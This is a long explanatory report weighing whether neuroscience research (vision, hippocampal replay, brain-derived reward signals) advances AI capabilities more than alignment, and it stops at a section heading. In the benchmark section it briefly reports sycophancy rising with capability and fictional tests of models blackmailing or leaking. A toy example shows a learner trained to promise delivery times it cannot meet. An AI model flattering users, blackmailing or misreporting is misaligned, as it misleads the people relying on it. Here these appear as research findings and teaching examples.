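# Which neuroscience research speeds up AI capabilities more than it helps alignment

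## What it means for brain research to favour capabilities or alignment

Neuroscience has fed ideas into artificial intelligence (AI) for decades. Adam Marblestone of the non-profit Convergent Research recounts in Asterisk that DeepMind built a program in 2013 that learned to play Atari games, partly by imitating how the brain replays memories and how dopamine neurons signal reward. More recently, some researchers have hoped that neuroscience could also make AI safer. These two uses are hard to separate, because a finding that helps people build safe AI may also help them build powerful AI sooner.

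Suppose a foundation that worries about AI can fund one of two respectable neuroscience studies, and wants to choose the one that does more for AI safety. The first would investigate how the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, learns. The second would trace circuits in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain that helps to control hunger, thirst, sleep and social behaviour.

An AI system's *capabilities* are what it can do, whatever goals it serves. *Alignment* means giving the system the goals and values its makers or humanity would want it to have. A program that was good at accounting and used that skill to embezzle would be capable but badly aligned. *Interpretability* is working out from a system's internal activity what it represents and why it acts as it does. It mostly serves alignment, since people will struggle to correct goals they cannot detect.

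Weighing research by its effect on both capabilities and alignment goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that a ban on a feasible technology with large commercial potential will probably fail, and that for some technologies a single breach would be enough for disaster. But people can influence how fast each technology arrives and, perhaps, in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines before the machines themselves. The idea is now often called *differential technology development*, meaning speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones.

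Bostrom did not include powerful AI among the technologies to slow, which is surprising given how people use the idea today. He thought early superintelligence was desirable because humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with other risks. This argument assumes that waiting would not reduce the dangers. If alignment methods can improve in the meantime, the order of development matters for AI as well.

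### The safety margin

Let C be the date at which powerful AI arrives, and A the date at which usable alignment methods arrive. The *safety margin* is C − A. It is positive if the methods come first and negative if they come too late. Now suppose a piece of research brings C forward by c months and A forward by a months. The new margin is

(C − c) − (A − a) = (C − A) + (a − c)

so the research has changed the margin by a − c. Research is *alignment-leaning* if a is larger than c, and *capability-leaning* if c is larger than a.

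In an invented example, powerful AI is 60 months away and usable alignment methods are 72 months away, which gives a margin of −12 months. A study that brings alignment forward by 6 months improves the margin to −8 if it also brings powerful AI forward by 2 months, but worsens it to −15 if it brings powerful AI forward by 9. So knowing that a project helps alignment isn't enough to decide whether it is worth funding on safety grounds.

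Both numbers are *counterfactual effects*, meaning the difference a piece of research makes compared with what would have happened without it. If another laboratory would have made the same discovery three months later, the discovery can hardly bring anything forward by more than three months, however important it is. Nobody can observe a or c directly, so a funder has to work with rough guesses. The funder's real aim is to raise the chance that the margin ends up above zero, and a − c is only a stand-in for that, since moving the margin from −40 months to −36 may help no one.

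The measure also leaves out medical benefits, misuse and the downsides of delay. Marblestone suggests that addiction, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression may all be failures in the way the brain teaches itself, so treatments alone could justify a study of the hypothalamus. A system that faithfully serves its operator will also serve an operator who wants a weapon. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) presents a formal model of how a developer might divide its computing power. In that model, a slower frontier gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. But the world then spends longer exposed to the risks of its current level and waits longer for the benefits.

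A more technical problem is that a and c depend on each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development runs twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI systems before the next replaces it. Part of c is then subtracted directly from a. Gains in capabilities could also increase a, because AI systems that can do research might speed up work on safety as well as on capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) grants this but warns that safety may gain less, since progress in safety is harder to measure.

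Some alignment work may not be able to start until fairly capable systems exist to practise on. This is a weaker reason to relax about c than people sometimes suggest. Suppose the practice systems arrive at date K and the remaining alignment work then takes L months. Then A = K + L, and the margin is (C − K) − L. Research that brings K and C forward equally leaves the margin unchanged, and research that brings C forward more than K shrinks it. A longer gap between the practice systems and the dangerous ones would help, but general acceleration does not provide one. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) went further in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, arguing that nobody needs to advance capabilities for the sake of safety, because rapid progress had already given safety researchers plenty to pursue.

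### Three ingredients and two parts of the brain

Explanations of why a study of the cortex would differ in a and c from a study of the hypothalamus usually start from the parts of a learning system. Marblestone lists three: the architecture, the learning rule and the training signal.

A toy program that estimates delivery times has an architecture, a training signal and a learning rule. Its *architecture* is a single multiplication, the distance in kilometres times an adjustable number w. Its *training signal* is the gap between the real delivery time and the estimate. Its *learning rule*, the procedure by which a network changes its connections in response to experience, is to add 0.01 × gap × distance to w. With w at 5, the program estimates 50 minutes for a 10-kilometre trip. If the van takes 80 minutes, the gap is 30, so the rule adds 0.01 × 30 × 10 = 3 to w, and the next estimate for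 the same trip is 80 minutes.

The signal could instead be the number of customers who place an order after seeing the estimate, with the multiplication unchanged and the rule nudging w towards whatever scores better. Short estimates sell, so w would drift downwards and the program would learn to promise deliveries that the van cannot make. Its ability to learn would be the same, and a better architecture or learning rule would make both the honest and the dishonest version learn faster. This is the basic reason for thinking that findings about how the brain learns favour capabilities, while findings about what its learning optimises for could favour alignment.

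Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, maps this distinction onto anatomy. His chapter *Two Subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, concerns *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that uses the same main algorithmic ingredients as human intelligence, whether engineers copied them or reinvented them. The chapter divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch. The *learning subsystem*, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume. It produces noise at first and becomes useful through experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs largely on innate rules. It controls reflexes and sends the learning subsystem its reward signals. In machine learning terms, it contains the *reward function*, the rule that scores how good or bad a learner's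 outcomes are.

On this account, a squirrel and a person have broadly similar learning systems but end up wanting very different things, because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards social status. Byrnes admits that he is oversimplifying.

Byrnes then asks which innate drives a brain-like AGI would have. It would probably need some of them, such as curiosity early in training, to become intelligent at all. It could do without social instincts, which underlie love, guilt and the sense of fairness. As evidence, he cites high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of these instincts yet understand the world well enough. A programmer could also invent a drive that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes expects developers to build in curiosity and the invented drives by default, but to include social instincts only if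 somebody works out how they function and persuades developers to add them, which is the safety argument for the hypothalamus study.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) uses recent atlases of cell types in the mouse brain to support the division between learning and steering subsystems. Regions such as the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, the brainstem and other deep structures have the greatest variety of neuron types. Different areas of cortex contain much the same types. We would expect this pattern if the learning subsystem grew by copying a general-purpose module and the steering subsystem grew by adding special-purpose circuits.

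The variety of cells in the steering circuits is weaker evidence that those circuits set goals for the learner. Chen and Macosko explain that swallowing alone requires an intricate dedicated circuit, so a brainstem full of reflexes would show the same variety. The stimulation experiments they cite are more direct evidence about goals, because activating particular groups of steering cells in rodents can produce thirst, itch or nausea. Chen and Macosko's support is not wholly independent, since they thank Byrnes for inspiring the concept and for help with the writing.

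Byrnes's account also resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory that stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes rejects that theory and holds that the earliest vertebrates already had simpler forms of both his subsystems. Marblestone is sympathetic to the account but calls it "far from validated in its details". He adds that it is of little use to AI safety if large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design.

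The division is a contested hypothesis, useful for making a first guess about a project and for framing the argument over which part neuroscientists should understand first. Even if it is right, it would be too simple to treat research on the cortex as bad and research on the hypothalamus as good. For example, a finding about curiosity would concern the steering subsystem but could make AI more capable. Marblestone also believes that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have neglected training signals. If so, new ideas about training signals might help alignment, but they might also be the ones that add most to capabilities.

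### How one roadmap screened its proposals

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, including Marblestone, is the fullest survey of how brain research might make AI safer. It describes how neuroscience could help through inspiration, data and tools. Inspiration means ideas, such as a learning rule that engineers reimplement in software. Data means recordings of brains and behaviour that developers can train a model on directly. Tools are methods, such as a technique for interpreting thousands of neurons at once that works equally well on an artificial network. Which of these channels the research uses affects whether it favours capabilities or alignment. An idea about learning can spread to every AI laboratory with almost no effort, whereas a method for inspecting networks mainly helps the people who inspect them, at least at first.

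Mineault and colleagues assessed seven proposals in four steps. First, they specified each proposal in enough detail to judge it. Second, they evaluated its impact on particular safety risks, with "a preference toward approaches that positively impact safety while not drastically increasing capability". Third, they evaluated its feasibility, including the tasks, animals and amount of data it would need. Fourth, they recommended where to do more work.

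They also sorted the proposals by the kind of safety each might bring. *Robustness* is coping safely with unexpected inputs. *Specification* is getting a system to do what people mean, which is close to alignment as defined above. *Assurance* is checking that a system works as intended, and includes interpretability. Proposals under *simulation* aim to reproduce human minds along with whatever makes them safe.

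| Proposal | What researchers would do | Kind of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory systems | Model the senses, find out what makes them robust, and build that into AI | Robustness |
| Embodied digital twins | Train models on brain activity and behaviour, then give them virtual bodies | Simulation |
| Biophysically detailed models | Simulate brains from maps of their wiring and recordings of their activity | Simulation |
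| Cognitive architectures | Scale up existing mathematical models of human thought | Simulation, assurance |
| Fine-tuning on brain data | Adjust existing AI systems using brain recordings | Specification, robustness |
| The brain's loss functions | Infer the signals that train and reward the brain | Specification |
| Interpretability | Apply neuroscientists' methods to artificial networks | Assurance |

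The screen is sensible but loose, because it is only a preference and has no numerical threshold for "drastically". It also tests for something slightly different from the safety margin. A project that advances capabilities modestly can still do net harm if it helps alignment even less, and one that advances capabilities a lot can be worth funding if it helps alignment even more. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing a with c.

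Mineault and colleagues are more cautious about treating humans as a model of safety. People wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, so a faithful copy of the brain would have those traits too. They propose copying only selected features, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, and concede that some attempts to replicate neural systems could increase risk.

### Attempts to measure the overlap

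Hendrycks and Mazeika offered a checklist for assessing safety research. Its questions include whether the work also promotes reasoning, planning or efficiency, and whether it advances safety only along with other capabilities. A yes suggests what they call "capabilities externalities" and counts as evidence, though not decisive evidence, against the work. The answers still depend on the judgement of whoever fills in the checklist, so it does not replace the guesses about a and c with data.

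Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used test scores because they distrusted such judgements. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests and calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by that score matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are the same, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

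Scores on around half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 82 per cent for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 81 per cent for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It was 79 per cent for MT-Bench, which scores how well answers match human preferences and is often used as an alignment test. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 68 per cent on average. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards, correlated negatively with capability, at between −28 and −43 per cent. The correlation for avoiding sycophancy was −67 per cent, meaning that more capable models were more inclined to repeat the answer the user preferred.

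These figures show that making a model more capable raises its score on many safety tests. They do not show how much safety research raises capability, which a funder needs to know for c. They are more useful as a warning about a, because if a project is expected to improve scores on a test like ETHICS, the next, larger model may have brought the same improvement anyway.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader check with 53 models and 56 tests in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with their rankings on capability tests than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of refusal and over-refusal were exceptions. The findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

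The evidence is less settled on what models do than on what they know. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) built a capability score from two knowledge tests. The score correlated at +0.60 with success on practical tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When the sample grew from 21 models to 40, the −0.44 shrank to −0.16, so a funder should not rely on either figure. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models turn to dangerous capabilities, also found only a weak link between that tendency and general ability.

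Estimating c for a particular technique requires a different comparison, between one model's capabilities before and after the technique is applied. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's judgements of answers to adjust an already trained model, has been tested this way. According to Chen and Macosko, it often lowers scores on some benchmarks while substantially improving how useful and safe people find the model. Judging by those benchmarks, c seems to be zero or negative. But a more useful model also attracts customers, whose money helps pay for the next model, and this comparison doesn't measure that effect.

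## Research on the visual system

The best-known neuroscience finding to influence AI led to the convolutional neural network, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s. The finding came from recordings of cats' brains, and published work documents the whole path from those experiments to commercial products. Vision research also produced the most concrete proposal in the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, which is to make AI systems see as reliably as animals do.

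### From cats to ImageNet

*Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) reports recordings from 303 cells in anaesthetised cats shown patterns of light on a screen. Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 as *simple*. A simple cell responds to a bar or edge at one angle and in one place, and turning the bar by more than five or ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly. The other 70 were *complex* cells, which also prefer one angle but respond to a bar anywhere within a fairly wide area.

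Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell collects signals from simple cells that respond to edges at the same angle but in slightly different positions. An edge at that angle anywhere in the area they cover would then excite at least one simple cell, which would excite the complex cell. They speculated that this was a step towards recognising a shape wherever it falls on the eye.

Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built the idea into a computer model 18 years later. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) stacked alternating layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells", named after simple and complex cells. All the S-cells in one sheet respond to the same feature at different positions. A C-cell responds strongly if at least one of the S-cells connected to it does. Fukushima knew that some experiments contradicted Hubel and Wiesel's scheme by showing that some complex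 cells receive signals that bypass the simple cells. He used the scheme anyway as an account of the main flow of information. The network learned to recognise patterns regardless of their position.

The neocognitron learned without being given the right answers. Its successors used *backpropagation*, a learning rule that works backwards from the error in a network's output to calculate how each connection should change. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) applied this rule to a network with the neocognitron's alternating layers, trained on digits mostly from handwritten US zip codes. The network misread 3.4 per cent of the test digits. Yann LeCun recalled in an interview with Mitchell for the podcast *Machine Learning* that products for reading cheques followed in the mid-1990s.

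In 2012, fifty years after the cat experiments, a much larger network of this kind entered the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe the network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It had five convolutional layers and 60 million adjustable numbers, and they trained it on 1.3 million images. According to Longterm Wiki, the right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the contest images. This result was far better than those of earlier methods, and it set off the modern boom in neural networks.

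### How the two cell types became two layers

Take a strip of nine pixels, dark on the left and bright on the right:

0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1

A filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. Sliding it along the strip gives eight outputs:

0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0

Each output plays the part of a simple cell, since it responds only to a dark-to-bright edge at its own position. The next layer *pools* the outputs, here by taking the largest of the first four and the largest of the last four, which gives 1 and 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the 1 in the row of eight moves too, but the pooled values are still 1 and 0. The pooled units therefore behave like complex cells. They register that there is an edge somewhere in the left half and ignore its exact place. (Le Cun and colleagues averaged instead of taking the largest value, with much the same effect.)

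The filter has two weights, −1 and +1, and all eight positions share them. If each position learned its own pair, there would be 16 weights, and if each of the eight units connected to all nine pixels, there would be 72. Sharing eliminates many more weights in a real network. In the first layer that Le Cun and colleagues used, each group of 576 units scans an image of 28 by 28 pixels through 5 by 5 windows, and each unit has one extra weight that sets its threshold.

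| Connections | Weights, nine-pixel strip | Weights, one group of 576 units |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit to every pixel | 72 | 452,160 |
| Local, with separate weights | 16 | 14,976 |
| Local, with shared weights | 2 | 26 |

Their network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights. A network with fewer independent weights is less likely to memorise its training examples and more likely to classify new ones correctly. This mattered a great deal when a large image collection held fewer than ten thousand digits.

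### Would engineers have found convolution without the cats?

Convolutional networks combine local connections, pooling and shared weights. Hubel and Wiesel's work suggested the first two. It did not show weight sharing, in which cells at different positions keep identical connections as they learn, and Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses do this.

Weight sharing can be justified without biology, because a letter looks the same wherever it sits on the page. In a 1985 report on backpropagation, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wanted a network to tell a T from a C at any position. They gave each unit a window of 3 by 3 squares and forced all the units to learn the same weights, so that position would make no difference. They acknowledge in a footnote that Fukushima had done something similar, so they may not have discovered the idea independently.

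LeCun's convolutional networks came only partly from neuroscience. He told Mitchell that Hubel and Wiesel's work and the neocognitron inspired him, and that his doctoral network copied the local connections of the visual cortex but did not share weights. He added weight sharing later because shifting an image does not change what it shows. Engineers also already had something close to convolution in the adaptive filters used in modems, which learn a small set of weights and apply it at every moment of a signal.

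Later theory suggests that the biological contribution was substantial. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) studies problems whose answer depends on a short pattern of neighbouring inputs, and proves that local networks without shared weights can learn them as well as convolutional ones can. On those problems, at least, the local connectivity suggested by the cat experiments is enough. Convolution was also unlikely to emerge from training alone, so someone had to think of it. According to *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022), networks with unrestricted connections had not developed it when learning to classify, unless researchers added constraints designed to produce it. The paper reports that convolution did emerge in its own experiments, but on a task designed to bring it out.

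Engineers would probably have invented LeCun's network without the cat experiments, though perhaps some years later. Suppose it had appeared in 1999 instead of 1989. That would still have been 13 years before the 2012 ImageNet breakthrough, which also depended on a huge set of labelled photographs and on fast graphics processors. The field would have lost some practical experience, and the breakthrough might have come a little later, but powerful AI would have been delayed by much less than ten years.

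### What has happened since

Since about 2013, AI has also contributed to neuroscience. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), the neuroscientist Jim DiCarlo said that decades of anatomy had mapped the connections between monkeys' visual areas without explaining how those areas process images. His group used AI engineering tools to train networks to recognise objects, and such networks became the best available models of the brain's object-recognition pathway.

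Engineers have also found that they can do without most of the convolutional design. The Vision Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer. It still applies the same weights to every patch, but it drops the local connections between layers. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on modest collections of images, and as well or better when trained on very large ones. This suggests that the knowledge borrowed from the cortex was partly a substitute for data and became less useful as data became plentiful.

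### Using brain data to resist attacks

The safety case for studying vision starts from a weakness that artificial networks have and people mostly lack. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay in The Transmitter by one of the roadmap's authors, describes a model that correctly labels a photograph of his chihuahua but confidently labels it a microwave after someone adds noise too faint for people to see. An input altered in this way is called an *adversarial example*. One explanation is that training images contain many subtle patterns that happen to predict the right label but mean nothing to people. A network learns to rely on these patterns, and an attacker can change them without visibly changing the picture.

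The standard defence is *adversarial training*, which means altering training images to fool the network and training it to label them correctly. It works, but it takes a lot of computing power. According to Mineault and colleagues, as of late 2024 the most robust networks for even small, simple images had taken about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first ChatGPT, and they were still less robust than people. Animals appear to have solved the problem, so perhaps a network could learn the solution from their brains.

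One way to attempt this is to build a *sensory digital twin*, a network that predicts how an animal's neurons will respond to any image. Researchers show a mouse thousands of photographs while recording from its visual cortex, then train the network to predict the recordings. A shared "core" turns each image into a set of features, and a separate "readout" for each neuron weighs those features to predict how fast that neuron fires. If the core captures how the animal sees, engineers could study it to learn what makes animal vision robust, or use it directly in an AI system.

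Building such twins looks feasible. Mineault and colleagues pooled results from ten studies and estimated how much recording a model would need to account for 80 per cent of the predictable variation in neurons' responses. Their estimates were 3 hours for macaque V1 (the first visual area of the cortex), 8 hours for mouse V1 and 26 hours for macaque V4, a later visual area. Recordings from several animals can also be combined. A core trained on eight mice needed only 16 minutes of data from a new mouse to match a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone. But most of these studies tested the models on images much like the training images, so accurate prediction does not show that a twin would withstand attacks or work on unfamiliar scenes. As far as Mineault and colleagues knew, nobody had trained a network on a large scale purely to imitate neurons and then tested whether it resisted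 attack.

Researchers had tried the less direct method of training networks to classify images in the usual way while using neural recordings to push the networks' inner workings towards those of an animal. The roadmap collects four such experiments, which compared the resulting network with one trained without the recordings.

| Neurons recorded | How researchers used them | Test | Gain in accuracy |
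|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 in mouse V1 | Rewarded the network for finding the same images similar as the neurons did | Random noise | 12.9 to 22.5% |
| 188 in macaque inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area | Rewarded a match between the network's activity and the neurons' | Adversarial attack | 9.6 to 20.9% |
| 102 in macaque V1 | Built a first stage that follows the biology of V1 | Strong adversarial attack | 18.1 to 37.1% |
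| 458 in macaque V1 | Made the network predict the neurons' responses as a second task | Corrupted images | 9.0% |

These gains are less impressive than they look. The first and last experiments used no attacker. In the second, one of the attacks could change each pixel's brightness by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a quarter of one brightness level out of 256, whereas a common test for small images allows changes of eight levels. The third used a strong attack and reported the largest gains, but ordinary networks have almost no defence against strong attacks, so the baseline was easy to beat. Mineault and colleagues point out that most of this work did not compare its networks with adversarially trained ones, which is the comparison that matters for safety.

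They ran a small simulation to make that comparison. Since nobody can record unlimited data from a brain, they used an adversarially trained network as a stand-in and trained a second network to match both its answers and its internal activity. The inputs were short artificial signals based on digits. With the smallest training set, the second network correctly classified 45 per cent of signals altered to fool it when it learned from the answers alone, and 62 per cent when it also matched the internal activity. Adversarial training alone reached 68 per cent. Combining it with matching added at most one percentage point, a gain that developers could also get by roughly doubling the computing power they use for adversarial training.

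Even this result overstates how well the method works, because the stand-in brain was known to be robust and its recordings had no noise. When Mineault and colleagues repeated the test with small photographs and added noise to the recordings, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. Real recordings are noisy, and a digital twin could filter out the noise before another network learns from it, but this is still only a proposal.

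It is also unclear whether individual neurons are robust. DiCarlo told the National Academies workshop that researchers had used AI models to find imperceptible changes to images that dramatically alter the responses of high-level visual neurons in animals. If people and animals still recognise the objects, their robustness may depend on how the brain combines information from many neurons or many glances, and a network that copied individual neurons' responses could miss it. Recording how neurons respond to adversarial images would help settle the question. Mineault and colleagues identify the lack of such recordings as a bottleneck, since researchers have so far trained networks on responses to unaltered images.

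### Fine-tuning on human brain recordings

A related proposal is to adjust a trained AI system using brain recordings from people. Ordinary training data specifies which answer a network should give, and the recordings would add information about how a person reaches that answer, such as which scenes the brain treats as similar. Mineault and colleagues hope that a system with more human-like representations would learn from fewer examples and generalise more sensibly. They also argue that a system that represents the world differently from people may misinterpret their instructions in unfamiliar situations, which would make this work relevant to alignment as well as robustness.

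Human data is much harder to use than animal data. Surgeons rarely have reason to place electrodes in a person's visual cortex. Functional MRI scans are safe, but each point in a scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, and many different models fit the results equally well. A developer who fine-tunes a model to match such scans therefore can't be sure that it sees as people do. Mineault and colleagues suggest training on macaque recordings first and then adapting the model with human scans. Hearing may be an easier place to start, because work on implants that restore speech could produce many recordings from people.

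This proposal also has a more obvious effect on capabilities than defending against attacks does, because any developer would benefit from systems that learn from few examples. Ankit Patel, a neuroscientist at the same National Academies workshop, suggested using very large maps of neural responses to pretrain vision systems and presented this as a way for neuroscience to help AI in general.

### Whether AI should see as people do

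*Beneficial Misalignment* (Cheung, 2026) disputes the assumption that more brain-like networks are better. By "alignment" Cheung means similarity between a network's representations and the brain's, not having good goals. He accepts that this similarity is a useful guide while machines are worse than people at a task, and that it is essential for modeling the brain. But he argues that once a system passes the human level, forcing it to process information as people do would hold it back. His example is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, which helped it win the game.

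Move 37 shows that unusual *behaviour* can be better than human behaviour, which is a narrower point than the one Cheung draws from it. AlphaGo chose the move with the help of convolutional networks, whose design was partly inspired by the visual cortex, so a brain-like structure did not stop it from playing unlike a human. Cheung may still be right that matching a network's internal activity to a person's would limit it more than borrowing a design from the brain does.

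If he is right, research that made AI easier to understand while slowing it down would improve the safety margin in two ways. But developers would have little reason to adopt a method that made their products worse, so the benefit would depend on regulation or on unusual restraint.

### Which way vision research leans

Past vision research sped up AI capabilities more than it helped alignment. It gave engineers a design that started the deep learning boom, and there was no comparable gain for alignment at the time. But it probably brought powerful AI only modestly closer, for the reasons above.

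A new finding about the visual cortex would probably advance AI capabilities much less today than it would have in the past. Patel told the workshop that engineers no longer need insights from neuroscience experiments to build powerful models, only more data and computing power. He made a partial exception for the brain's ability to learn from few examples, which could inspire more efficient algorithms. A project on this ability deserves more caution than one that maps how cells respond to edges.

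The safety effect also looks small so far. Robustness helps against attackers and on unfamiliar roads, but it does not give a system better goals, and a badly aligned system with reliable vision would be more dangerous. Companies also have commercial reasons to pursue robustness, since a self-driving car that a sticker can fool would be hard to sell. In the simulation by Mineault and colleagues, matching the robust network also improved accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the technique raised capabilities along with robustness. Vision research has arguably done more for safety through sparse coding, which interpretability researchers later adopted.

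For most vision projects, both a and c are probably close to zero, so a funder would need other reasons to pay for them. The strongest candidate for safety funding is an experiment that records neurons' responses to adversarial images, uses them to build a network, and compares that network with adversarially trained ones at equal cost and under strong attacks.

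## Research on memory and the hippocampus

Most AI systems stop learning when their training ends, but animals learn throughout their lives. Some researchers think the brain's memory system shows how to close this gap, so memory research could still do more for AI capabilities than vision research. Much of the relevant work concerns the hippocampus, a small curved structure on each side of the brain that people need to remember new events.

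### A fast store that teaches a slow one

In 1957 Scoville and Milner described HM, a patient whose surgery had removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue. HM's intelligence was intact and he remembered the distant past. But he could hardly form new memories of events, and his memory of the weeks or months before the operation was poor. Patients like him can still learn skills through practice, such as tracing a shape while watching their hand in a mirror.

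McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, explained this pattern with the theory of complementary learning systems. On their account, the hippocampus stores individual events quickly, while the cortex learns general patterns slowly. The hippocampus then reactivates recent memories in the cortex. Each reactivation changes connections in the cortex a little, until the memories no longer depend on the hippocampus.

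Experiments on rats support this. Rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience performed no better than chance when tested on it, but rats whose hippocampus was damaged later did much better. If memories only faded with time, the older ones could not have survived better.

Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) explain in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* why one learning system would not be enough. An animal that meets a lion at a watering hole needs to avoid the place after a single encounter. But a neural network that makes large changes to its connections to fit one event can abruptly lose what it has learned about other, harmless animals, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. The cortex can avoid this by learning in small steps, with new events mixed in among old ones, as long as another system stores the memory of the lion in the meantime.

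Neuroscientists have observed this reactivation in rats. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus, called place cells, fire when the rat is at a particular spot. When the rat later rests or sleeps, the cells for a recent route fire again in sequence, about 20 times faster than before. Disrupting the bursts of activity that carry this *replay* impairs the rat's long-term memory, so replay seems to contribute to memory rather than just accompany learning. Replay also departs from what the rat experienced, in that it favours places where the rat found a reward and sometimes joins pieces of different routes into a new shortcut.

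The theory draws heavily on computer science. McClelland and colleagues based their argument that the brain needs two systems partly on how artificial networks fail when they learn one thing after another.

### How the Atari agent used replay

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) describes a DeepMind program that learned to estimate how many points each joystick action would eventually earn. The program used *experience replay*. After each move, it stored a record of the current screen, its action, the reward and the next screen. It kept the most recent million frames. At every learning step, it drew 32 of these records at random and adjusted its network to fit them.

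Random sampling helps because successive moments in a game are nearly identical, so a network that learns from them in order sees very little variety at a time. The program's current behavior also affects what it learns from next. If it tends to move left, most of its new experience will come from the left side of the screen, which can skew its choices further. Mixing in old records reduces both problems and lets the program learn from each record many times.

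An invented example shows how reusing experience speeds up learning. An agent walks through three rooms and earns 1 point on leaving the third. Its estimates of the rooms' values all start at 0. Each time it leaves a room, it sets that room's estimate to the points it just earned plus 0.9 times its estimate for the next room. After one walk, the estimate for room 3 is 1, but the other two are still 0 because the agent updated them before room 3. It needs two more walks to raise the estimate for room 1. If it instead stores the three steps from the first walk and replays them backwards, it sets the estimates for rooms 3, 2 and 1 to 1, 0.9 and 0.81 without walking again.

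The 2013 program beat earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report that a later version beat earlier methods on 43 of 49 games, and that switching replay off caused a "severe deterioration in performance". *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reports that choosing which records to replay, instead of sampling them evenly, further improved performance on 41 of 49 games.

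### Whether the idea came from the brain

DeepMind researchers Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues wrote in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that experience replay was "directly inspired" by theories of how the brain's memory systems interact.

But the engineering method is two decades older than the program. Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, used experience replay in a 1991 conference paper, *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. The journal version, *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992), gives a practical reason for it. Existing algorithms used each experience once and threw it away, which was wasteful when some experiences were rare and others, such as those involving damage to a robot, were costly. Lin also suggested replaying experiences in reverse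 order.

Lin's work predates both the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats, which Wilson and McNaughton published in 1994, and the 1995 theory. Lin may have indirectly absorbed something from earlier ideas about the hippocampus, including David Marr's 1971 model. DeepMind's 2013 paper cites previous engineering work for replay and gives engineering reasons for using it.

Both accounts could be partly true. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had published research on patients with hippocampal amnesia, and knowing that brains replay memories may have persuaded him that an old, little-used technique was worth trying again. Hassabis and colleagues argue that neuroscience can validate existing AI methods as well as inspire new ones. Validating a method is a much smaller contribution than supplying it. DeepMind could have found replay in the literature it was already citing without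 the hippocampal recordings, so the recordings probably made little difference.

The case for biology is stronger with *episodic control*, in which an agent stores particular situations along with the best result that followed, and chooses its next action by looking up the most similar ones. Lengyel and Dayan, two theoretical neuroscientists, argued in 2007 that this would help most when an animal has little experience of its surroundings. Hassabis and colleagues recount that when AI researchers tried it about nine years later, the gains were indeed largest early in learning.

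### Protecting old knowledge from new

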